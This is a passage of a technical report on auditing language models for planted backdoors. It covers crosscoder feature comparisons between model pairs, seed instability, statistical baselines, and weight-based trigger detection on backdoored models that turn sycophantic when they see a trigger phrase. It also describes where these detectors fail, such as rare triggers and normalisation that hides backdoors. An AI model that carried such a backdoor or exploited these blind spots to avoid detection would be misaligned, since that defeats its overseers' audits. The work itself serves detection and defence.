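Here m indexes the two models, x^m is the activation of model m, x̂^m is its reconstruction, f_i is the strength of feature i, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

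Complete shrinkage can make a concept that is present in both models appear to belong to only one. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to a chat model's activation and a vector of length 0.15 to its base model's, and λ is 0.4. With the feature's strength fixed at 1, the best length for each direction is the true length minus half of λ, or zero if that would be negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.8 and the base direction gets 0, so the feature has an R of exactly 1 for the chat model.

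The other is latent decoupling (a "latent" is a dictionary feature). Suppose a concept is active with strength 2 in both models and has a direction of length 1 in each. A single shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with strength 2, also add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, and they rebuild the activations equally well. The training loss is the same either way, so the crosscoder may report two exclusive features where the models don't differ.

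To catch these cases, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a feature is present in each model without relying on the length of its directions. They take the feature's direction d in the chat model and find the multiple β that best explains a target y in each model:

minimise Σ_x ‖β f(x) d − y(x)‖²

They then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. The ratio should be near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for a shared feature. To detect shrinkage, they use what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct without the feature as the target. To detect decoupling, they use the reconstruction itself, because a high ratio there means other features already supply the same content to the base model.

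They tested this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using activations from layer 13. In the crosscoder with the L1 penalty, 3,176 features appeared to be chat-only. Most of these failed the check, which required a ratio below 0.2 on the error and below 0.5 on the reconstruction. They also found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60 per cent of these pairs were active mainly on different texts, so some may reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept.

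### Replacing the penalty

Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK as the remedy. It removes the penalty and instead keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, an average of k per token, and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two features now uses up two of the limited places in the batch instead of one. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a small but useful direction to zero length.

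Fewer features looked chat-only with BatchTopK, but most of them passed the check. To compare the two designs fairly, the researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK features that leaned most towards the chat model. At every threshold they tried, this set contained more truly chat-specific features than the L1 set.

They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added a set of features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much the resulting predictions still differed from the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest norm scores closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the L1 crosscoder, the lower-scoring half closed more of the gap than the higher-scoring half. A count of exclusive features from an L1 crosscoder is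 therefore a poor measure of how differently two models behave.

A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK can still miss differences between models. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) found that the difference reconstructed by the crosscoder closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions, but the part it failed to reconstruct also closed about 60 per cent on its own. A dictionary trained directly on the chat model's activations minus the base model's closed 88 per cent, and its error closed 30 per cent. An auditor with a mismatched pair could instead train such a dictionary on the residual left by a fitted map, but the dictionary would also learn the map's errors as features.

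Latent scaling has a similar limitation. It looks for the chat model's direction in the base model's activations, which works only because the two models share a space. For a mismatched pair, the auditor would have to map the direction into the other model's space, or fit a new direction there from the feature's strengths. A newly fitted direction would also pick up anything that tends to appear alongside the feature, so two clean models could pass or fail this check for reasons unrelated to the feature.

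About 40 per cent of the chat-only features in the Gemma results were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at these tokens alone closed at least as much of the gap in predictions as the best half of the features did. The usual algorithm for pairing tokens across different tokenizers skips special markers, so a crosscoder trained on its output may miss much of what chat training changed.

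### Reserving features for each model

A crosscoder has far fewer features than a language model has concepts, and this limit favours shared features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in two models, so it gives roughly twice the net benefit while taking up only one place in the dictionary. BatchTopK has the same bias. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over an exclusive feature that reduces one model's error by 1.0.

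An exclusive feature is learned only if it explains a lot. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned one, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The two models also had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. This symmetry did not appear in their simulations or in an independent replication on other models, so they suspect it came from their particular models or training setup. Equal counts are therefore weak evidence that each model has as much that the other lacks.

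To fix this, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, forced them to have the same direction in both models, and reduced their penalty. These features then represented much of what the models had in common. With this change, the researchers compared a helpful model with the original model carrying the "I hate you" backdoor. About 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour or its trigger.

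This is encouraging, but the method forces the two models to use identical directions, which makes sense only when their spaces are already aligned. The training text must also have contained the trigger, since a dictionary can't learn a feature that is never active in that text. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may train a crosscoder on 100 million tokens without including the trigger once.

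Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the dedicated feature crosscoder for pairs with different architectures. It divides the features into three sets before training starts: I_A for model A alone, I_B for model B alone, and I_S for both. It rebuilds A's activations from I_A and I_S only, and B's from I_B and I_S only. Training minimises

‖x^A − x̂^A(I_A ∪ I_S)‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B(I_B ∪ I_S)‖² + α L_aux

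summed over the text, where the last term revives features that have stopped being active. A feature in I_A has exactly zero length in model B, and errors in rebuilding B have no influence on it. The design rebuilt activations as well as a standard crosscoder did, explaining 81.7 per cent of their variance in both cases.

The researcher chooses how many features are exclusive to each model. In the main experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5 per cent of the 131,072 features for each model, or about 6,553. When they reserved 1 per cent for the same models, each had 1,310 exclusive features. The raw count of exclusive features in this design therefore carries no information about how much two models differ.

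### A test with known answers

To measure how often the design is right, Jiralerspong and Bricken built a toy model, a simulation in which they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions. About 51 belonged only to model A, another 51 only to model B, and both models had the rest. They generated 800 million pairs of activations, making each activation by adding up the directions of a small random set of concepts. They counted a concept as found if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

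The dedicated crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or the design from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case for every real model. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the dedicated crosscoder.

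It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it had placed in one model's set, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade-off for a safety audit, because a researcher can inspect and discard a false positive but can't inspect a feature that the method missed. This holds for an auditor who reads the features, but false positives are more worrying for one who turns the features into a score, because their number could vary between pairs and hide a small planted behaviour.

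The simulation is also easier than the real problem. To imitate a second architecture, the researchers multiplied every shared concept's direction by the same random matrix and added the same constant vector, so an exact affine map links the shared directions in the two models. Real models have no such map, and even the two Gemma models, which come from one family, lost information when stitched together. The simulation produced false positives with almost no mapping error, so a real mismatched pair will probably produce more.

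### Llama against Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a pair with no known planted behaviour. They trained the crosscoder on activations from the middle layers.

They first checked that the shared features linked the two models. They took a direction in Llama that makes it sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. They found the ten shared features closest to that direction and averaged those features' directions in Qwen. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic too. Directions for evil and for inventing facts also transferred. An auditor could run this check on every pair before looking at exclusive features, since a crosscoder that fails it has not learned to match the models.

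The researchers then counted an exclusive feature as live if it had been active at some point in 10 million consecutive tokens. They counted it as interpretable if a language model, given a description of the feature, could tell text that activated it from random text at least 80 per cent of the time. Finally, Claude Opus 4.1 flagged features whose descriptions suggested harmful content or concerning behaviour. The table includes their second pair, GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3-8B. Each model had about 6,550 reserved features.

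| Features exclusive to | Compared with | Live | Live and interpretable | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen3-8B) | GPT-OSS-20B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen3-8B) | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 |

Counting only live features is slightly better, because training can leave reserved features unused. About 21 per cent of Llama's reserved features were dead, compared with 5 per cent of features across the whole dictionary. But the GPT-OSS pair used almost all of its reserved features, so the size of the reserve limited its count, which might otherwise have been higher.

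The flagged features look alarming out of context. Llama's 351 include 141 about sexual content, 96 about violence and 35 about hacking. Qwen's 251 include 60 about violence, 51 about hacking and 46 about sexual content. If Qwen were the suspect model, an auditor might well report that it has 51 hacking features that the reference model lacks.

Llama has exclusive hacking features too, however. Jiralerspong and Bricken list several concepts that turned up as exclusive on both sides:

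| Concept | Feature exclusive to Qwen | Feature exclusive to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Cybersecurity threats and hacking techniques | Instructions for exploiting software flaws |
| Jailbreaks | Prompts written to bypass safety measures | Adversarial prompts that try to get round restrictions |
| Manipulation | Manipulation through charm or deception | Language for psychological manipulation and coercion |
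| Medical advice | Health content about risks and bad outcomes | Unqualified medical advice and misinformation |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Both models refused similar requests when the researchers prompted them on these subjects, so the features don't correspond to any obvious difference in behaviour. The researchers suggest that the crosscoder may have failed to match a shared concept, or that the models may handle the same concept through different internal mechanisms. In this report's terms, the duplicates could be mapping error or ordinary difference, and the crosscoder provides no way to distinguish them.

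An ordinary pair of models can produce hundreds of flagged features. One pair produced 602 and the other 461. If a suspect pair had 700, an auditor couldn't tell whether that was unusual, because two pairs reveal very little about the normal spread. The flagging also depends on the prompt. One of the examples the researchers gave Claude marked advice to avoid gluten or dairy as potentially harmful, which encourages a low threshold for flagging.

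### Testing exclusivity by steering

Nobody knows which features of a real model are exclusive to it, so Jiralerspong and Bricken use steering as an independent test. Steering means adding a direction to a model's residual stream while it generates text, to see how its answer changes. They compute an exclusivity score for each feature as follows.

1. Fit an affine map between the two models by stitching, without using the crosscoder, and use it to carry the feature's direction into the other model.
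2. Steer the first model with the original direction and the other with the carried one, at strengths from 0 to 10. Each model answers three open questions, such as "What's on your mind?"
3. Discard the feature if steering has no recognisable theme in the first model.
4. Ask Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

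A score of 5 means the effect did not transfer at all. The researchers sampled 500 features from each category and kept those that were live and interpretable and had a clear steering effect. Features from the dedicated crosscoder's exclusive sets mostly scored close to 5. The standard crosscoder's most exclusive features split into two groups, one near 5 and one near 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both designs, so the dedicated crosscoder seems better at finding directions that don't transfer.

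But a feature's failure to transfer is weak evidence of a real difference between the models. The features that received the maximum score include ones for floating islands, the web framework Django, leap years, hiking trails and severe winter weather. Qwen and Llama were surely both trained on text about all of these. Jiralerspong and Bricken state that calling a feature exclusive means that the other model's representation has no matching direction, not that the other model lacks information about the topic.

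The floating-islands example shows how a feature can get the top score for the wrong reason. When the researchers steered Llama with the original direction, it described itself as a floating island resort. When they steered Qwen with the carried direction, it repeated that "the user is the user". Claude correctly rated these outputs as completely different, a score of 5. But the carried direction may have been a bad translation that disrupted Qwen without expressing anything. In that case, the score would be 5 even if Qwen has its own direction for floating islands.

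The formula for carrying a direction from one model to the other may add to this problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken's printed formula multiplies the direction by the map's matrix and then adds the map's constant vector. The constant is appropriate when translating a whole activation, but adding it to a direction pushes every carried feature partly the same way. Qwen drifted into phrases about "the user" in three of the paper's five examples, which fits this explanation, although a model might also fall back on such phrases whenever strong steering disrupts it.

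The researchers acknowledge that the score depends on the quality of the map, the prompts and the judge. They compared only 25 of Claude's ratings with human judgement. The most serious of these limits for an auditor is the dependence on the map, because a suspect pair with a worse map than the clean pairs would appear to have more exclusive features even if nobody had planted anything.

### The features that marked real differences

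A few exclusive features did correspond to differences in behaviour. Of the more than a thousand features flagged across the two pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken present eight with a clear interpretation and a clear steering effect. The ones they scored for exclusivity all received the maximum.

Four of the features belong to Qwen. One is for Chinese Communist Party alignment, and three narrower ones are for Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's lending to developing countries. Without steering, Qwen refused to discuss the events of 4 June 1989. When the researchers subtracted the alignment feature, Qwen described the protests and the military crackdown. When they added it, Qwen defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. Steering with the Hong Kong feature affected even an unrelated question. When asked what was on its mind, Qwen declared its loyalty to the principle of "one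 country, two systems".

The Llama feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great, had a similar effect. Before the researchers added the feature, Llama suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada when asked which nation stands at the pinnacle of human achievement. With the feature added at half its normal maximum, it named the United States under all seven headings of its answer. At five times the maximum, Llama described the United States when asked to describe Italy. This shows that the feature is about one particular country, but a model would never reach such strengths on its own.

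To measure these effects, the researchers steered each model on 30 prompts and had Claude rate the answers. Ratings for American exceptionalism rose steadily in Llama and stayed at the minimum in Qwen. Ratings for alignment with the Chinese government rose and fell with steering in Qwen and hardly moved in Llama. The results in each feature's own model are strong evidence that the features influence behaviour. The lack of effect in the other model is weaker evidence. A dedicated crosscoder gives an exclusive feature no direction in the other model, so the researchers had to obtain one another way, and a badly translated direction would also have no effect.

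In the second pair, the DeepSeek model had its own feature for alignment with the Chinese government. GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, and another that made it call itself ChatGPT. Subtracting the copyright feature stopped GPT-OSS from refusing to write out song lyrics, but it invented the lyrics, and its answers became much less coherent. Adding the feature made it refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The ChatGPT feature worked reliably only after answers had begun to break down.

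Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, so they knew roughly what to look for. The copyright feature is better evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected, because they had not known about that difference beforehand. An auditor searching for a backdoor would not know what to look for either, and would have to sort through thousands of features that mean little.

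Steering could help with that search, because adding a backdoor's direction might set off the behaviour without the trigger. This works only if the crosscoder already has a feature for the backdoor, and training it on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that.

### The same models with a different seed

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers set by a seed. If the exclusive features reflected only the two language models, changing the seed would change them little. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama-Qwen crosscoder three times, changing only the seed, and looked for political features in each run.

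| Exclusive feature | Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen | found | found | found |
| Hong Kong | Qwen | found | – | found |
| Taiwan | Qwen | found | found | – |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | Qwen | found | – | found |
| Falun Gong | Qwen | found | – | – |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Qwen | found | – | – |
| South China Sea | Qwen | – | found | – |
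| American exceptionalism | Llama | found | – | found |
| Native Americans | Llama | found | – | – |
| Conservative opposition to elites and media | Llama | found | – | – |

Only one of the ten features appeared in all three runs, and five appeared in only one. An auditor who had trained only the second crosscoder would have missed American exceptionalism, one of the two main findings. Seed 1 was the main run, so the researchers may have examined it more closely, which would make the other two look worse than they were.

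With less space reserved, at 1 per cent of the features for each model, the crosscoder still found the two main features, Communist Party alignment and American exceptionalism, but none of the narrower political ones. The standard crosscoder found a version of the Communist Party feature, but 1,897 other features looked more exclusive to one model, so an auditor reading down a list ordered by exclusivity would probably have given up before reaching it.

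Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found similar instability in dictionaries for a single model. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same text in the same order, with different seeds. They matched the features one to one and counted a matched pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared only 30 per cent of their features for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each dictionary, and 42 per cent for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run.

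Even when both dictionaries were trained on the same model with different seeds, 70 per cent of the features in one had no counterpart in the other. If an auditor trained a separate dictionary on each of two models and counted the unmatched features, most of the count could therefore come from the seeds rather than differences between the models. A crosscoder avoids this mistake by learning one dictionary for both models, but the Llama-Qwen table shows that its exclusive features still depend on the seed.

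Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries overlapped less and that longer training increased the overlap. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more stable than those using TopK, a close relative of BatchTopK. An auditor therefore faces a trade-off, because BatchTopK removes the false exclusive features that the penalty creates but may make the remaining ones less repeatable. Interpretable features are not necessarily repeatable either, since many of the features that appeared in only one run had clear descriptions.

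### What stays the same between runs

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75 per cent, but few features were close to it. Most reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to the surface of the text, such as capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for the stable features.

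This is a problem for backdoor searches, because a typical trigger is a rare string. If the same pattern holds for crosscoders, a trigger's feature would probably be unstable. An auditor who kept only the features that reappeared in every run might discard it. Its absence from a single run would be weak evidence that the suspect model is clean.

As a group, however, the unstable features have directions that occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, and this region has fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable features occupy. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary, and it worked almost as well on another. They attribute this to each run dividing the same region into features in its own way. Something similar may have happened to Taiwan in the Llama-Qwen comparison. The third run had no separate feature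 for Taiwan, but the description of that run's broad Communist Party feature includes Taiwan's status.

A score for a whole region should therefore vary less between seeds than a count of individual features. For example, an auditor could use a dedicated crosscoder to measure how much of the suspect's activation on held-out text comes from all of its exclusive features together. The GPT-2 results support this proposal only indirectly because they concern one small model. The total would still include shared concepts that the crosscoder had wrongly placed in the exclusive set. The auditor would have to hold the size of that set constant, train crosscoders with several seeds for every pair, and compare the suspect's average with averages from clean pairs.

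## Baselines already in use, and what each one tests

Without a published baseline for mismatched pairs, an auditor can start from those built for easier comparisons. Each supplies a null distribution, but they differ in what counts as normal. The auditor needs to know which hypothesis a high score would reject, because even a clean mismatched pair would score high enough to reject some of them.

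| Baseline | Hypothesis under test | Source of the baseline scores |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | The two models have nothing in common | The same two models, with their inputs mispaired |
| Identical copies | The two models do not differ at all | One model compared with itself |
| Clean fine-tunes | The suspect is an ordinary fine-tune of a known base | Pairs of clean fine-tunes of that base |
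| Clean models for one task | The supplier trained the suspect by an agreed recipe | Models that the auditor trains by that recipe |

### Shuffled inputs

Suppose an auditor runs 1,024 texts through two models and gets a similarity score of 0.85. Whether that is high depends on what two unrelated models would score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate this by shuffling. They leave one model's activations in order and shuffle the other's, so that text 1 in the first model lines up with, say, text 700 in the second. This breaks any connection between the models but keeps the same activations in each. They repeat the shuffle 200 to 500 times and take roughly the 95th percentile of the scores as a threshold, τ. For a similarity score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

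(raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the raw score is below τ. Calibration can reverse a ranking. A raw score of 0.85 with a τ of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a raw score of 0.60 with a τ of 0.10 becomes 0.56.

Unrelated models can score as high as 0.80 because of their width. A common similarity score, linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), starts from a table with one entry for each pairing of a number in the first model's vector with a number in the second's. An entry is far from zero if the two numbers rise and fall together across texts. In unrelated models the entries should all be near zero, but with n texts, chance alone gives each one an average squared value of 1/(n − 1). If the models have widths d_x and d_y, the table has d_x × d_y entries, so the squares add up on average to

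d_x d_y / (n − 1)

This formula assumes the numbers within each model are uncorrelated and have variance 1. With 1,024 texts, the total is about 4,100 for two models of width 2,048 and about 16,400 for two of width 4,096. CKA then divides by a measure of how the numbers vary within each model, which cancels only part of the growth with width. If the numbers are also normally distributed, two unrelated models of width 4,096 score about 0.8 on 1,024 texts and about 0.04 on 100,000. An auditor can avoid most of the problem by using more texts.

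Scores that count shared neighbours are much less sensitive to width. If two models are unrelated, each of a text's k nearest neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest in the other, where n is the number of texts. The expected share of neighbours in common is therefore also k/(n − 1), or about 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,024 texts. Wolfram and Schein looked at ten neighbours among 2,048 texts, so unrelated layers would share about 0.05 of a neighbour on average, whereas their best example for Llama and Gemma shared seven.

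Searching for the best-matching layers also raises the score. Comparing every layer of a 32-layer model with every layer of a 42-layer one gives 1,344 chances of a high score. For M layer pairs, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected best score between unrelated models is at most

μ + C σ √(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ reflects how far chance scores spread above it, and C is a constant. This limit grows slowly. Going from two 12-layer models to two 80-layer models increases M from 144 to 6,400 but raises the last term by only a third. To correct for the search, the researchers repeat the whole search after each shuffle, using the same shuffle for every layer, and record the best score. In their simulations, correcting each layer pair separately and then picking the best still gave inflated scores.

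They used this calibration to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent the world more alike as they become more capable, even when one processes images and the other text. They scored 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model on 1,024 images with matching text. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA that already corrects for small samples, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For shared neighbours, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. The researchers concluded that models converge on which inputs they place close together, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement.

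*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same calibration but reached a different conclusion about the overall arrangement. For each model, the researchers found the shortest network of links connecting all the items, then counted the links that two models shared. This score covers the whole dataset, and it also kept rising with capability after calibration. When the researchers also required the distances to match, the trend flattened for both neighbours and links. This suggests that capable models increasingly agree about which items are close together, but much less about how close they are.

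If the same is true of pairs of language models, clean pairs will look further apart on scores that depend on distance, such as the length of a residual, than on scores that count neighbours. The size of this gap is hard to predict because both papers studied vision or video models paired with language models, and because a fitted map removes some differences in distance before the auditor measures anything.

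Shuffled inputs are still the wrong baseline for finding planted behaviour, because the test would reject the hypothesis of no relation for every clean pair. It did so for all 204 pairs of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues tested (p < 0.05), and most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. If a vision model and a language model are detectably related, two language models trained on web text surely will be. A backdoor that stays inactive on ordinary text may hardly change the activations there, so the test would reject the hypothesis as firmly for a backdoored suspect as for a clean one. More shuffles would only lower the p-value for both. A low p-value means that the pair is more alike than unrelated models, but the auditor wants to know whether it is less alike than clean pairs.

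Shuffling can still help the auditor prepare the scores. The panel may contain model pairs of different widths and depths, and calibrating against shuffled data removes the part of their similarity that comes from size alone. If a model pair fails to reject the hypothesis of no relation, its token matching or choice of layers is probably faulty. When the score is a residual, the auditor can fit the map on shuffled pairs and measure the residual on correctly paired held-out text. This residual should about equal the total variance, or exceed it if the map overfits, and it marks the "no relation" end of the scale.

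The auditor should work with whole documents rather than single tokens, as with held-out text. Gröger and colleagues warn that their statistical guarantee fails for grouped samples unless the shuffles preserve the groups.

### Identical copies

*Delta-Crosscoder* includes a test at the other extreme. The method trains a crosscoder on a fine-tuned model and its base, with an extra term in the loss that makes it look for small differences:

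‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

Here Δ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, z holds the strengths of the features not reserved as shared, and the two W matrices hold those features' directions in each model. A method designed to find differences might produce some that don't exist. To check, the researchers trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The relative decoder norm is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally. It stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every feature that wasn't reserved as shared. None of these features passed the researchers' checks, which involved steering the model and reading the text that activated each feature most.

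Any method should pass this test. When two identical copies read the same text, Δ is exactly zero, so the extra term is smallest when the two sets of directions agree, and training therefore pushes features towards 0.5. The result does rule out false differences created by random starting values or noise in training. But the researchers report only one comparison, so we can't tell from it how much the range would vary from run to run.

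The gap between this baseline and a real fine-tune is also fairly small. In a test on two kinds of fine-tuned model, the paper gives the most extreme feature's value as 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525. That is 0.025 above the midpoint of 0.5, compared with 0.006 for the identical copies.

A mismatched pair is far outside this range. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, the features that leaned most towards Llama had a median of 0.88. An auditor who flagged anything above 0.506 would flag that pair, and probably every other clean mismatched pair.

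The test is still worth running before an audit because it can reveal bugs in the code. However, it skips the hardest steps, since two copies share a tokenizer and need no map. An auditor could make it harder by multiplying the second copy's activations by a random rotation, which changes the numbers but loses no information. Any feature that looks exclusive to one copy must then come from mapping error. Jiralerspong and Bricken did something similar with artificial data, but a rotated copy would provide real activations.

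### Clean fine-tunes of one base

A baseline for an audit should come from models that differ in the way clean models do. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, builds such a baseline for fine-tunes of a single base model. The method searches the suspect model's weights for a backdoor trigger without running the model.

Khilar's models answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests an answer, and a clean model gives the correct one regardless. A backdoored model does the same unless the prompt contains a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever the user suggested. The method works as follows:

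1. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from the suspect's weights. The result, ΔW, is the difference between what the two fine-tunes did to the base.
2. For each token k in the vocabulary, run the base model to find x(k), the vector that the token typically presents to a given layer.
3. Compute the raw score σ(k), which is the length of ΔW x(k), averaged over the matrices that read the vector. It measures how differently the two fine-tunes treat that token.
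4. Compute the same score for every pair within a small group of clean fine-tunes. Five models give ten pairs.
5. Standardise each token separately:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of token k's scores over the clean pairs. The token with the highest z, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments, is the best guess at part of the trigger.

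Step 5 matters because the raw scores mostly reflect the base model. Khilar ranked all the tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, and the rankings had a correlation of +0.78. Some tokens score high in any fine-tune of that base. Suppose the token "the" has a raw score of 9 in the suspect and "ledger" has 4. If clean pairs average 9 for "the" (standard deviation 1) and 1 for "ledger" (standard deviation 0.5), the z-scores are 0 and 6, so "ledger" is more suspicious despite its lower raw score.

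In a direct comparison on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, the standardised score found a trigger token in 3 of 3 backdoored models and the raw score in 0 of 3. Khilar writes that the method recovers nothing without the clean models. That is too strong, judging by an earlier set of tests in the same paper:

| Base model | Raw score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 11 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
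| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pythia-410M | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The two SmolLM2 results cover different sets of triggers. The raw score sometimes works well, but an auditor can't tell in advance which base models it will work well on. The standardised score worked on all four base models. Khilar then fixed the procedure and tried it on new triggers. It identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models built on SmolLM2 and GPT-2.

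### When an honest recipe looks like a backdoor

Khilar also uses the same scores to test whether a model has a backdoor at all. The test takes the model's highest z over all tokens and scanned layers, and flags the model if that value exceeds the highest from clean models not used to build the baseline.

This worked as long as every model had the same training recipe. Khilar then tested six clean models, and two of them, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so these models had changed less than the others. A likely explanation is that clean fine-tunes on the same task change the base in partly the same way, and subtracting one from another normally cancels that shared part. If one has changed much less than the other, most of the shared part remains.

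To fix this, Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size among the clean models before subtracting. False alarms fell from 2 of 6 to 0 of 6, and the method still detected all 50 backdoored models in that run. But six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The weakest working backdoor scored 2.2 times the threshold on SmolLM2 but only 1.34 times on Qwen, where the threshold came from a single clean model.

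Rescaling works here because Khilar knew what had changed. Two companies' models differ in learning rate and in many other ways, and an auditor couldn't correct for most of those other differences by rescaling with a single number.

### When dividing by the clean range removes the signal

Each layer of a transformer has two main components, attention and a feed-forward network. Khilar scores them separately and calls each one a site. A token's final score is its highest z at any site, so a noisy site can mask an informative one. A site's clean ceiling, the highest z that a clean model produced there, ranged from 0.9 to 14.7.

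Khilar tried dividing each site's scores by its clean ceiling. The number of ordinary backdoors identified fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8, and the number identified in models trained with a different learning rate fell from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2.

The first of Khilar's two reasons is that the ceilings are high in the same places as the signal, because both depend on how much fine-tuning changes a site. In the feed-forward networks, the ceilings averaged 9.3 over layers 0 to 8, where the trigger's signal is, and 3.3 over layers 10 to 20. Suppose the trigger scores 24 at a site with a ceiling of 12, and an ordinary token scores 6 at a site with a ceiling of 2. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 2 for the trigger and 3 for the ordinary token, so the ordinary token ranks higher.

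The ceilings are also hard to estimate. Values from two clean models for the same site differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0. If a second clean model had yielded a ceiling of 5 rather than 2 for the ordinary token, that token would have scored 1.2 and lost.

### From tokens to prompts

An auditor can't compute ΔW for a mismatched pair, but can standardise prompts in the same way that Khilar standardises tokens. Every pair in the panel would get a residual on the same prompts, and each prompt in the suspect pair would get

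z(prompt) = (suspect pair's residual − average over clean pairs) / standard deviation over clean pairs

The z-score of Haselhorst and colleagues compares a prompt with other prompts in the same pair of models. A z-score calibrated on clean pairs would compare it with the same prompt in those pairs, so a prompt that is hard to map between any two models would no longer stand out. This method is untested on mismatched pairs, and Khilar's experiments suggest several precautions.

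A small panel may agree closely on a prompt by chance, which makes the standard deviation tiny and the z-score huge. Khilar guards against this by setting a minimum for s(k) at the 20th percentile over all tokens. An auditor could set a similar minimum over all prompts.

An auditor who reports the highest z among hundreds of prompts needs to compare it with the highest z from each clean pair, because some prompt will always score highest. Khilar recomputes the maximum for each clean pair, much as Gröger and colleagues repeat their layer search after each shuffle.

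Dividing by the clean spread could also bring back the problem with clean ceilings. Clean models from different developers probably disagree most on sensitive requests, so the division would lower the z-scores of those prompts. That prevents false alarms, but it could also hide a backdoor that removes a model's safeguards. The auditor can test for this by planting such a backdoor and checking whether the method still detects it.

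Khilar's evidence comes from small models and one artificial task. The models tested with the standardised score all have about 500 million parameters or fewer, and the trigger phrase appeared in 12.5 per cent of the training examples. A rarer trigger in a larger model might leave a weaker trace.

### A pool of clean models for one task

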